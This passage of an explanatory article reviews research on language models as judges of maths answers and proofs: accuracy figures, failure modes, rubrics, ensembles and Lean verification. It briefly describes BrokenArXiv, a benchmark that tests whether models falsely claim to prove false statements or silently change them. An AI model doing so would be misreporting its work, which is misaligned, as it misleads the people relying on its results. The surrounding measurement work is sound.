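| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9 | 69.6 | 63.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

(*JudgeBench* prints Llama's two solving scores the other way round. That must be a slip, because 63.27% is 62 out of 98 but isn't a possible score on 56 questions.)

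All four models did better at judging maths solutions than at solving maths problems, though for Llama the difference was one question. They did better at solving coding problems than at judging solutions to them. Tan and colleagues conclude that logical errors in maths are relatively easy to identify.

However, a judge choosing between two responses gains much more from guessing than a solver does. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, and one that guessed but chose the same response in both orders would score 50%. If GPT-4o had ignored the reasoning in the maths responses, solved each problem itself, picked the matching response whenever it was right (58.9% of the time) and guessed otherwise, it would have scored between 69% and 79%, depending on how consistently it guessed.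 Its actual score was 75%, so the result doesn't show that it checked the reasoning in the responses.

Scores on *JudgeBench* have since risen a great deal. With the same prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, an early reasoning model, scored 87.5% on maths and 89.8% on reasoning. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.4% for Qwen3.5-35B across all subjects, on a larger set that adds 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two papers use different scoring rules, so small gaps between their results mean little.

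These high scores don't show how well a model judges answers to questions at or beyond its own level. The pairs come from questions at the limit of what GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could answer in 2024, and newer models can presumably answer many of them easily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are a better guide. It scored 64.3% on the pairs made from GPT-4o's responses but only 44.8% on the pairs made from its own, which include only questions it sometimes gets wrong.

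### Why judges reject correct solutions to hard problems

*Variation in Verification* is the most detailed study of how such errors arise. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, each as both a generator and a judge: GPT-4o and 14 open models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. The problems comprised:

- 2,347 maths problems from eight benchmarks, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad level
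- 1,196 college-level knowledge questions with up to ten options
- 901 language-reasoning questions, most of which ask what follows from a short text

Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The difficulty score of a problem x is the average success rate of the generators:

d(x) = mean over generators of (correct attempts ÷ 64)

A high d means an easy problem. For each problem, each judge marked eight attempts from each generator, four correct and four incorrect where possible, and wrote an explanation before each verdict.

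Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct solutions that judges accepted, fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, across model families and in all three domains. The true negative rate (TNR), the share of incorrect solutions that judges rejected, showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The judges' explanations suggest why. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the same colour, and the contents match if he moves either of those two, so the answer is 2/6 = 1/3. The generators rarely got this right (d = 0.075), but a small Qwen model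 did. GPT-4o, as the judge, accepted that there were six possible outcomes and two favourable ones, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty and had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, check GPT-4o's explanations for mistakes in solving the problem. It found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, and the share fell as problems got easier.

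That leaves most of the false rejections unexplained. The labels depend only on the final answer, and correct answers to hard problems more often come from faulty reasoning, so judges may have rejected some of these solutions for real flaws. The decline in the true positive rate is probably real, but the labels may exaggerate it.

### How accurate re-solving would be

A judge could ignore the candidate's reasoning altogether, solve the problem itself, and accept the candidate only if the two answers agree. Let q be the probability that the judge's own answer is right. On a question with k options, if wrong answers are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, then

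TPR = q

TNR = 1 − (1 − q) ÷ (k − 1)

A judge like this beats a coin toss only if it solves the problem more often than guessing would (q > 1/k). If it always gets a three-option question wrong, its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 0.5, because half of the wrong answers it judges differ from its own. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.25, compared with 0.44 for a ten-option question.

Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 0.5 on hard language-reasoning problems, some of which have three options, and they explain it this way. They found no below-chance accuracy on the ten-option knowledge questions or on maths, where wrong answers are so numerous that two are unlikely to match by chance. A worse-than-chance result is hard to explain if the judges were checking the steps of each argument, so on the language-reasoning problems, at least, they were probably solving the problems again.

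### Why strong generators' mistakes get through

The generator had the largest effect in Zhou and colleagues' study. They compared generators on the same maths problems, using only those that every generator had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, had a TNR of 0.68 on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model, but only 0.17 on those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one, which means it accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's incorrect solutions. TPR was above 0.7 for most pairings of judge and generator and approached 1 for the strongest generators, so a judge can accept nearly all of a strong generator's solutions, correct or not.

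Weaker generators make cruder mistakes. One problem asks for the probability that two numbers, each drawn at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. The correct answer is 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. This solution contradicts itself, so a judge can reject it without knowing the correct answer. GPT-4.1 mini checked 98,782 incorrect responses for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers, and found them less often in responses from stronger generators. Strong generators more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reasoned coherently from there.

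Faulty answer keys may account for some of the drop in TNR. If a key is wrong, a strong generator is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer. The benchmark counts that answer as incorrect, so a judge that accepts it appears to have missed a mistake. Zhou and colleagues accounted for equivalent forms of an answer, but that doesn't fix a wrong key. Wrong keys seem unlikely to explain the whole fall from 0.68 to 0.17, though nobody has measured how much they contribute.

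The pattern held for a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and under two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem before assessing the candidate. If the judge had solved it independently, it should have accepted a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake. So either judges make many of the same mistakes as strong generators, or having the candidate's solution in the prompt influences the solution the judge presents as its own.

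Zhou and colleagues also tested two judges that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode. Their TPR was also higher on easier problems. Unlike the ordinary judges, they caught more mistakes on easier problems too, in all three domains, so longer reasoning seems to help them use what they know. Their TNR still fell as the generators got stronger.

Filtering solutions with a judge helps weak and middling generators most. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. With strong generators, filtering with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised the success rate by at most about 10 points at any level of difficulty.

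### Does a judge need to be able to solve the problem?

Over all problems together, Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's balanced accuracy rose roughly in line with its own success rate as a solver. Separating the problems by difficulty gives a less tidy picture. These are their approximate figures for maths:

| Difficulty score d | Judge's own success rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
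| 0.2–0.3 (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B: 0.4; Qwen3-32B: 0.6 | about 0.7 for both |
| 0.4–0.5 (medium) | another model: 0.5; Qwen3-32B: 0.8 | about 0.70 and 0.75 |
| 0.9–1.0 (easiest) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B: both near 1 | about 0.1 apart |

The relationship between solving and judging ability was close to linear only on medium problems, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, better solvers were hardly better judges. Zhou and colleagues suggest that none of the models was good enough at these problems for the differences between them to matter. On the easiest problems, two models that could solve nearly everything still differed as judges, so being able to solve a problem isn't enough to catch other models' mistakes on it. GPT-4 had shown the same weakness in 2023.

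The judge that only re-solves the problem provides a baseline for these figures. On maths problems with many possible answers, its TNR would be close to 1, so its balanced accuracy would be about (1 + q) ÷ 2. For Qwen3-32B on medium problems, q = 0.8, which gives 0.90. Even if all its wrong answers matched the candidate's, its balanced accuracy would be 0.80. Qwen3-32B actually achieved about 0.75, so it would have judged better by solving the problem itself and comparing only final answers, without seeing the candidate's reasoning.

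Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tried something close to this. They had six models answer 160 questions on business and finance, many of which need calculation, and 40 on maths and reasoning. Experts labelled the 1,200 responses, and five of the models then judged them with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person. Krumdick and colleagues report Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The results for judging single responses depended heavily on whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

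| Agreement with experts (κ) | Judge had been right: no reference | Judge had been right: human reference | Judge had been wrong: no reference | Judge had been wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

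Without a reference, agreement on questions that the judge had answered incorrectly was little better than chance. Those questions may be harder to judge, and κ also depends on how many of the responses are correct, so comparing the two halves of the table is somewhat risky. The evidence for the effect of the reference is stronger because it comes from verdicts on the same responses. A human reference raised GPT-4o's κ from 0.16 to 0.81, which suggests that GPT-4o could follow the responses well enough and lacked only the answer.

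A judge's own answer was a useful reference only when it was right. When the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response, supplying their own answers improved agreement for all five on questions they had answered correctly, but for none on questions they had answered incorrectly, where GPT-4o's κ fell from 0.30 to 0.16. People don't have to write every reference themselves, because on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its expert-confirmed answers worked almost as well as human-written ones (κ of 0.61 against 0.69). Confirmation matters because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench were wrong or badly reasoned.

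Training experiments also suggest that solving and judging draw on shared skills. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge solutions before training it to generate them, which improved its solving accuracy more than training on solving alone. Judging written proofs may depend less on raw ability. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models, though up to 25% less consistent.

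In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models gained little from judging their own solutions. Better solvers were generally more accurate judges, but they gained no more than weaker solvers did. Recent models may gain little because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A preference for solutions that resemble a model's own may also limit the gains.

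### Which problems a judge can grade

A judge can grade answers it could never have found when a fixed procedure is enough to check them, as with prime factors or a completed Sudoku grid. Checking is easier than solving in those cases, but a short program would do it more reliably. For written solutions, the weakest part of the argument that judging is easier than solving is the assumption that the judge checks the solution. Judges often solve the problem again or accept a coherent mistake. The evidence supports trusting them mainly when they can solve the problem themselves and the generator is weak enough to make obvious mistakes.

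A judge can still be useful as a filter. If its true positive and true negative rates are both 0.7, in line with the balanced accuracy on hard maths problems above, and the generator is right 25% of the time, 44% of the solutions it accepts would be correct. But it would accept 40% of all solutions, so its acceptance rate would be a poor estimate of the generator's 25% accuracy.

Most of these numbers come from 2024 and 2025 models. Current judges can solve many problems those models could not, so they can grade a wider range. But generators have also improved, and a new judge may grade an equally new generator no better than Qwen2.5-72B graded Qwen3-32B. Before relying on a judge, it makes sense to have it answer a sample of problems with known answers, without showing it any candidate solutions. If it fails many of them, writing reference answers will help most on problems of that kind.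 A judge that passes still needs to be tested on incorrect solutions from the generator it will judge.

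## Judging proofs and individual reasoning steps

MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, uses an LLM judge for final answers but not for proofs. *BEYOND BENCHMARKS* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge gave the right verdict on 99.65% of responses when it compared final answers with a reference. Models write their proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every inference. The paper's reasons for this are that LLM judges may be biased on such hard tasks and that human grading is slow and expensive. In the 2025 Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer competitions, the official juries graded the models' proofs.

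Expert grading is still the standard that LLM judges have to meet. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used experts to grade models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), because benchmarks at the time scored only final answers. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own research, also paid experts to grade full solutions. Its graders spent two days at Harvard on work that takes half a year or more for a typical paper proof, and a team member told Scientific American that it was "kind of a painful, thankless task".

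### Why proofs are harder to judge than answers

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² + n is even for every positive whole number n, and a candidate writes: "For n = 1, 2 and 3 the values are 2, 6 and 12. These are all even, so n² + n is always even." The claim is true and the arithmetic is right, but three cases can't settle infinitely many. (A real proof takes one line: n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even.)

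A judge can't grade a proof by matching its conclusion to a reference answer, because the question already states the conclusion. A reference proof helps less than a reference answer, since a correct proof may take a different approach. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge of both final answers and proofs. On problems with final answers, adding the expected answer to the prompt raised the judge's precision from 60% to 92%. On olympiad proofs, adding a marking scheme raised it only from 23% to 24%. Correct proofs were rare in that collection, which keeps precision low for any lenient judge, but a useful marking scheme should still have helped the judge reject more of the wrong proofs.

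A single gap can invalidate a whole proof. If line 3 of a 30-line argument is false and every later line depends on it, the remaining 27 inferences don't establish the conclusion, even if each is valid. But the error may not matter if line 3 is a side remark.

To give partial credit, a judge needs a marking scheme, or rubric. For example, the scheme for a USAMO 2025 problem about the digits of large powers gives a point for finding a formula for each digit. Ospanov and colleagues, who planted errors in proofs of such problems, deducted more for errors in the fundamental stages, because a gap there usually leads to more lost points later. If a candidate takes a route that the scheme doesn't cover, the judge must decide how many points the partial progress deserves.

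Researchers can disagree about which proofs count as correct. In ProofBench, experts graded competition proofs from 0 to 7. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* counts only a 7 as correct, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues also count a 6, so a judge that accepts a 6-point proof would be scored differently in the two studies. People also make mistakes when they label proofs. The Open Proof Corpus has more than 3,000 labelled proofs, and an estimated 90.4% of its human verdicts are correct. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B already agrees with 87.7% of the human verdicts when it takes a majority of eight votes. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore consider the corpus unsuitable for testing strong judges, since a better judge would be marked wrong when it disagreed with an incorrect label.

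### Finding the first wrong step

Asking for the location of an error, as *ProcessBench* does, is one way to make sure that a judge rejects a solution for the right reason. Suppose a judge names exactly the right step in 60% of the faulty solutions and clears 90% of the sound ones. Its F1 score, as the benchmark defines it, would be:

2 × 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72

The same judge might reject 85% of the faulty solutions, sometimes by pointing to the wrong step. Its balanced accuracy would then be 0.875. A step-level score can therefore understate how well a judge separates good solutions from bad ones, but it's more useful for repairing a solution by following the judge's comments.

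*ProcessBench* includes olympiad-level problems, but its solutions lead to final answers, and *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes most of their reasoning as elementary. A judge that does well on *ProcessBench* may still struggle with long proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested judging proofs one step at a time. They had a model split each proof into steps, then asked it about each step separately while it could still see the whole proof. They accepted a proof only if every step passed. This raised precision, but the judge rejected so many correct proofs that its overall accuracy fell.

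This can happen because errors accumulate over many steps. If a judge correctly passes 98% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will pass every step of a sound 30-step proof only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). Guo and colleagues had reported better results from step-by-step checking, so the outcome probably depends on how a pipeline divides the proof and combines the verdicts. A rule that tolerates one doubtful step would accept more correct proofs but also accept proofs whose only error is in that step.

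### A separate judge for each kind of flaw

Another way to divide the work is by type of error. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, did this for IneqMath, a set of 200 olympiad-level test problems that have checkable answers but still require proof-like arguments. Instead of asking for a proof that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b, such a problem might ask for the largest C that makes a + b ≥ C√(ab) always true. One judge checks the final answer, and four more each look for one kind of flaw:

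- a general conclusion drawn from a few examples, as in the attempt at n² + n
- a missing or unjustified step
- an approximation, such as 1.414 for √2, where the argument needs an exact value
- an arithmetic error, which the judge looks for by turning the calculations into Python code

A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five judges.

Sheng and colleagues first tried a single judge instructed to check everything, but it agreed poorly with people's labels on 80 solutions. On the same solutions, the five specialised judges reached an average F1 of 0.93.

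The average includes a perfect 1.00 for the final-answer judge, which has by far the easiest task. The four judges of reasoning average 0.91, and the arithmetic judge manages only 0.80. Its accuracy of 0.71, precision of 0.68 and recall of 0.98 imply that it caught only about a third of the solutions with arithmetic errors. (This takes "no error" as the positive class, which fits the judge's habit of passing almost everything on the test set.)

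Sheng and colleagues chose the models behind the four reasoning judges for their performance and cost. If they measured that performance on the same 80 solutions, as seems likely, the scores are somewhat too high. The solutions also came from the development set, whose problems were easier because the team had moved problems there that experts found too easy for the test set. The 0.93 is therefore not an estimate of the judges' accuracy on the test set, where the solutions are presumably harder to judge.

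On the test set, 29 models averaged 43.0% correct final answers, but only 5.0% of their solutions passed all five judges. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 37.0% of answers right and 21.0% of solutions passing. The judges found that 85.0% of all solutions had missing or unjustified steps and 59.7% contained conclusions drawn from examples.

False rejections can't explain most of the fall from 43% to 5%. If the judges' recall held on the test set and their errors were independent, they would together pass about 91% of sound solutions. False rejections could explain the whole gap only if the judges were much harsher on the test problems. Deciding which steps are unjustified still takes judgement, however, and a less strict marker would pass more solutions.

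A step judge can also pass most solutions because they contain little to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of the problems correctly, yet the arithmetic judge passed 99.5% of its solutions. The default limit of 10,000 tokens probably cut many of them short, since the model's results improved with a higher limit.

### Six models as judges of olympiad proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026) compares two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models as judges of complete proofs. The open models are GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 at 35 and 122 billion. The proofs are models' attempts at olympiad-level problems, taken from three expert-graded sets: ProofBench, ProofArena and IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 proofs. The judges see the problem and the proof but no reference solution or marking scheme.

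Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5 model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, with a false acceptance rate that averaged 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models'. These errors are "false negatives" in the study, where a positive means a flaw was detected. The smaller models rejected valid proofs at similar or lower rates than the frontier models, with a mean difference of 1.1 points.

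Prompt wording mattered more than the choice of model. The study used an open-ended prompt, a prompt based on a marking scale, and a strict prompt that told the judge to go through the proof step by step. The strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points at high reasoning effort, because it led the model to reject correct proofs. A judge that reads line by line may flag a step that a later part of the proof justifies.

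The same strict prompt had helped the Qwen3 judge that Mahdavi and colleagues tested on proofs. Compared with a general prompt, it raised precision from 18% to 58%, while the share of correct proofs that the judge accepted fell only from almost 100% to 87%. This judge was far too lenient with the general prompt, so it benefited from stricter instructions, whereas GPT-5.2 apparently did not need them.

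Stricter verdicts weren't always better, though. On a set of solutions with final answers, half of them right, the strict prompt made the Qwen3 judge reject 84% of the solutions with right answers, yet only 65% of those it accepted had right answers. Some of the rejected solutions may have deserved it for faulty reasoning, but the judge was not very good at picking out wrong answers.

The study measures self-consistency by asking each judge about the same proof three times and counting how often all three verdicts agree. This is a fairly demanding test, because a judge that gives its usual verdict nine times out of ten would be unanimous in only 73% of cases (0.9³ + 0.1³). Even the less consistent of the frontier judges scored about 7.6 points higher than the best open model. More reasoning made every model more consistent.

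The smaller judges accepted flawed proofs in two characteristic ways, which the study also found in the other models. In one, the judge repeats the flawed argument and approves it. On the n² + n example, it would repeat that 2, 6 and 12 are even and accept that the claim follows. In the other, the judge silently repairs the proof. It would factor n² + n as n(n + 1), conclude that the claim is true, and accept an attempt that never made this argument. In the study's own example, a proof omitted part of a case analysis, and GPT-OSS-120B invented the missing justification instead of marking the gap as an error.

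Because of the second failure, mathematical ability can both help and hurt a judge. A judge needs some ability to recognise a gap in a proof, but if it can easily fill the gap itself, it may not count it as a gap.

### Combining several prompts

To test whether the smaller models could detect these errors at all, the study had the coding agent Claude Code write and revise prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. The study used 140 flawed proofs in which GPT-5 Mini had located the errors with the help of a correct proof and a marking scheme. People checked 15 of these error descriptions. The agent arrived at 12 prompts, and at least one of them led the judge to the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs. The best single prompt the study reports told the judge to assume that the proof was wrong until convinced otherwise, and with it the judge found the right error in 108.

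One prompt makes use of the judge's tendency to repair proofs. The judge must list any changes needed to make the proof correct, and reject the proof if there are any. On the n² + n attempt, the judge would have to list adding the factorisation, and therefore reject the proof.

This shows that GPT-OSS-120B can find most of the errors, but not that it can judge proofs well. If a proof fails whenever the model objects to it under any of 12 prompts that encourage suspicion, many correct proofs will fail too. With one of those prompts alone, the model rejected 37.3% of correct proofs.

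The agent therefore ran a second search, this time for balanced accuracy. It produced an ensemble of 12 calls per proof, five with the same general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones. One specialised prompt has the judge write down what the problem asks and what the proof shows, then compare them. Another has it check the conditions of every theorem the proof uses. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

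The agent tuned the ensemble only on GPT-OSS-120B, but the ensemble also helped the other open models. On ProofBench, the smaller Qwen3.5 model's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Using the best single prompt 12 times worked less well because its votes on a doubtful proof shifted together, so the total could fall on either side of the threshold. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt worked no better than using an ordinary prompt.

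The study concludes that frontier models aren't essential for verifying proofs. That may be right for balanced accuracy, but frontier models may still matter where accepting a flawed proof is the more serious error. With the ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs on IMO-GradingBench, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. (The paper mistakenly describes 0.14 as "well below" 0.05.) The 14% may also be slightly too low, because the benchmark includes the 200 proofs on which the agent tuned the ensemble.

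The difference matters when correct proofs are rare. The ensemble rejected 14% of correct proofs, so if only 5% of candidates were correct, 24% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. For a judge that accepted only 5% of flawed proofs, that share would be 46%, even if it rejected 20% of the correct ones.

### Grading proofs out of seven

A correct-or-incorrect verdict does not distinguish a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one. Ospanov and colleagues tested whether judges could assign the full range of olympiad grades. They started with correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and inserted errors that should lower the grade by a certain number of points, such as unjustified claims and theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. Two annotators graded the 48 resulting solutions.

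The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's κ for graded scales:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ 49

Here, Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance. Because the weights are squared differences in points, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

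The two annotators gave identical grades to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their kappa was 0.76, which none of the 20 models reached. The table gives results for some of the models, using the average of 16 grades per solution. "Bias" is the average number of points by which the model's grades exceed the human ones.

| | Reference and marking scheme: κ | Bias | Problem and proof only: κ | Bias |
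|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

It is not clear that the best model is worse than a human grader, because with only 48 solutions to six problems, the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could be chance. But the true gap could also be larger. The 0.69 is the best result from many combinations of model and sampling method, so it may be too high. The 0.76 measures how closely the two annotators agree with each other, while the models' figures measure agreement with the final human grades. If those grades draw on both annotators' opinions, each annotator probably agrees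 with them more closely than 0.76 suggests. For most of the models, the gap is too large for these uncertainties to change the comparison.

The marking scheme helped the strongest judges but hurt some of the others. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the weaker judges treated the scheme as a list of points to hand out and gave credit for most lines whether or not the proof had earned it. The biases in the table fit this explanation. On average, GPT-5 Mini gave 1.5 points too many with the scheme and almost the right total without it. GPT-4o gave nearly full marks to almost every proof.

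Asking repeatedly and averaging the grades brings only small gains. Ospanov and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, MABGrader, based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. Each possible grade g, from 0 to 7, is a machine. The model first writes a defence of every grade, then plays the part of a judge and rates how fair a chosen grade is. In round t, the method examines the grade with the highest value of

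μ̂_g + c√(2 ln t ÷ N_g)

where μ̂_g is the average rating so far, N_g is the number of times the method has already examined that grade, and c controls how readily it tries neglected grades. With 16 rounds, a reference proof and a marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose to 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a majority vote over 16 ordinary grades. For Qwen3.5-27B it rose from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already good, improved only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method doesn't work without a reference proof, so it can't help with unsolved problems.

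Planting errors lets researchers control how serious each mistake is, but the planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make. All 48 solutions started as correct reference proofs. A judge with the same reference could find many of the errors by comparing the two texts, which wouldn't work on a proof that a model generated. Researchers also can't use the set to test whether judges reject valid proofs that take an unfamiliar route. The mix of errors reflects how people built the set, since logical gaps are the largest group, at 35%, partly because they are easy to plant.

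The judges' kappa also depends on who plants the errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 planted them in solutions to the same six problems, kappa was 0.07 higher on average than on the human-made set. Mistakes that arise naturally during an attempt to solve a problem could therefore shift kappa even more, in either direction.

### When every candidate proof is wrong

Mahdavi and colleagues tested GPT-5 on proofs with natural mistakes. They used GPT-OSS to produce 24 candidate proofs for each of USAMO 2025 problems 5 and 6, the two hardest they considered, and had GPT-5 mark them at a high reasoning setting. All 48 proofs had critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven and rejected 41, an accuracy of 85.4% (the paper gives 87.2%).

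GPT-5's accuracy was 85%, but every proof in the test was wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how many correct proofs GPT-5 would have accepted. It does show that someone who generates many attempts at a problem the generator can't solve, and keeps the ones the judge accepts, can end up with only wrong proofs.

GPT-5 must have misjudged some of the same proofs repeatedly. Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither majority voting nor giving GPT-5 a correct solution solved the problem. If GPT-5 had accepted each wrong proof with an independent 7 in 48 chance on each attempt, a majority vote over five verdicts would have cut the expected number of acceptances from seven to about one. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-OSS, which generated the proofs, so the misjudgments didn't result from a weaker model judging a stronger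 one.

Ordinary test sets can hide this weakness, because a judge may score well on them without following the mathematics. On the Open Proof Corpus, Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any other proof that contains a row of three dashes, and rejects the rest. It was right 65.1% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (61.4%). The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes. A small classifier that used only a numerical summary of each text was right 75.3% of the time, more often than Claude Sonnet 4. These results don't prove that LLM judges use such cues, but they mean that 70% accuracy on that set is no evidence of mathematical understanding.

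A fairer test would include correct and incorrect proofs of the same problem from the same generator, so that a judge could not tell from the subject or style which proofs are correct. Mahdavi and colleagues did this for final-answer problems, where labels are easy to obtain. For proofs, someone would have to find a problem that the generator solves only some of the time and pay experts to grade the attempts.

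### Reducing what the judge has to check

Some benchmarks are designed so that the judge doesn't need to find the error in a proof. In BrokenArXiv, one of the MathArena benchmarks, models are asked to try to prove a false statement from research mathematics. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to decide whether the model claims to have proved the statement, changes it without saying so, admits that it can't prove it, or points out that it is false. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with a person's on 100 responses. The two agreed on 95, and the person was wrong on three of the other five.

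GPT-6 Astra did not claim to prove the statement in any of its 168 responses to the August 2026 edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and admitted that it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. Such honesty would save human checkers a lot of work, but the benchmark can't show whether the model's proofs of true statements are correct.

Lean checks the argument in place of the judge. The generator writes its proof as code, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. A proof with gaps or misapplied theorems fails, however persuasive its style. In MathArena's ArXivLean benchmark, the model receives a problem both in words and as a formal statement, and must supply the proof. Another tool checks that the model hasn't changed the meaning of the statement.

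Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Suppose a theorem is about positive numbers smaller than 1, but the person translating it into Lean writes "whole numbers" by mistake. No positive whole number is smaller than 1, so the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from them. Lean would then accept a short proof that doesn't establish the original theorem. A formula can also look the same in Lean as on paper but mean something different. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

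For ArXivLean, models translated the statements into Lean and checked the assumptions and conclusions. A team member with Lean experience then compared each statement with its source. Comparing statements is much less work than grading proofs, because a theorem usually takes a few lines and its proof may take many pages. It also has to be done only once per problem, however many models attempt it. An LLM judge could help, but if it accepted a wrong translation, the error would affect every proof of that statement.

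Checking an existing proof written in ordinary language is harder, because someone has to translate the argument as well as the statement. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* notes that automatic translation still struggles with the ambiguity of written proofs. If the translated proof fails, the original may be wrong, or the translation may have left out a step mathematicians consider obvious. A failed check is therefore weak evidence against the original proof, and a successful check supports it only if the translation is faithful.

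Requiring proofs in Lean also changes what a benchmark measures. The reviewer for ArXivLean kept only statements whose proofs seemed feasible to write in Lean, because models otherwise scored close to zero. On the September 2026 edition, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of the statements and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%, although GPT-6.1 Sol was ahead on the other two MathArena benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have done better on ArXivLean because it is better at coding.

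## Biases that change verdicts without changing correctness

A judge is biased if its verdicts depend on something that has no bearing on whether a solution is correct. Suppose s and s′ are two versions of the same solution, one in plain text and one with headings and bold type. The bias is the difference in how often the judge accepts them, averaged over many solutions:

bias = P(judge accepts s′) − P(judge accepts s)

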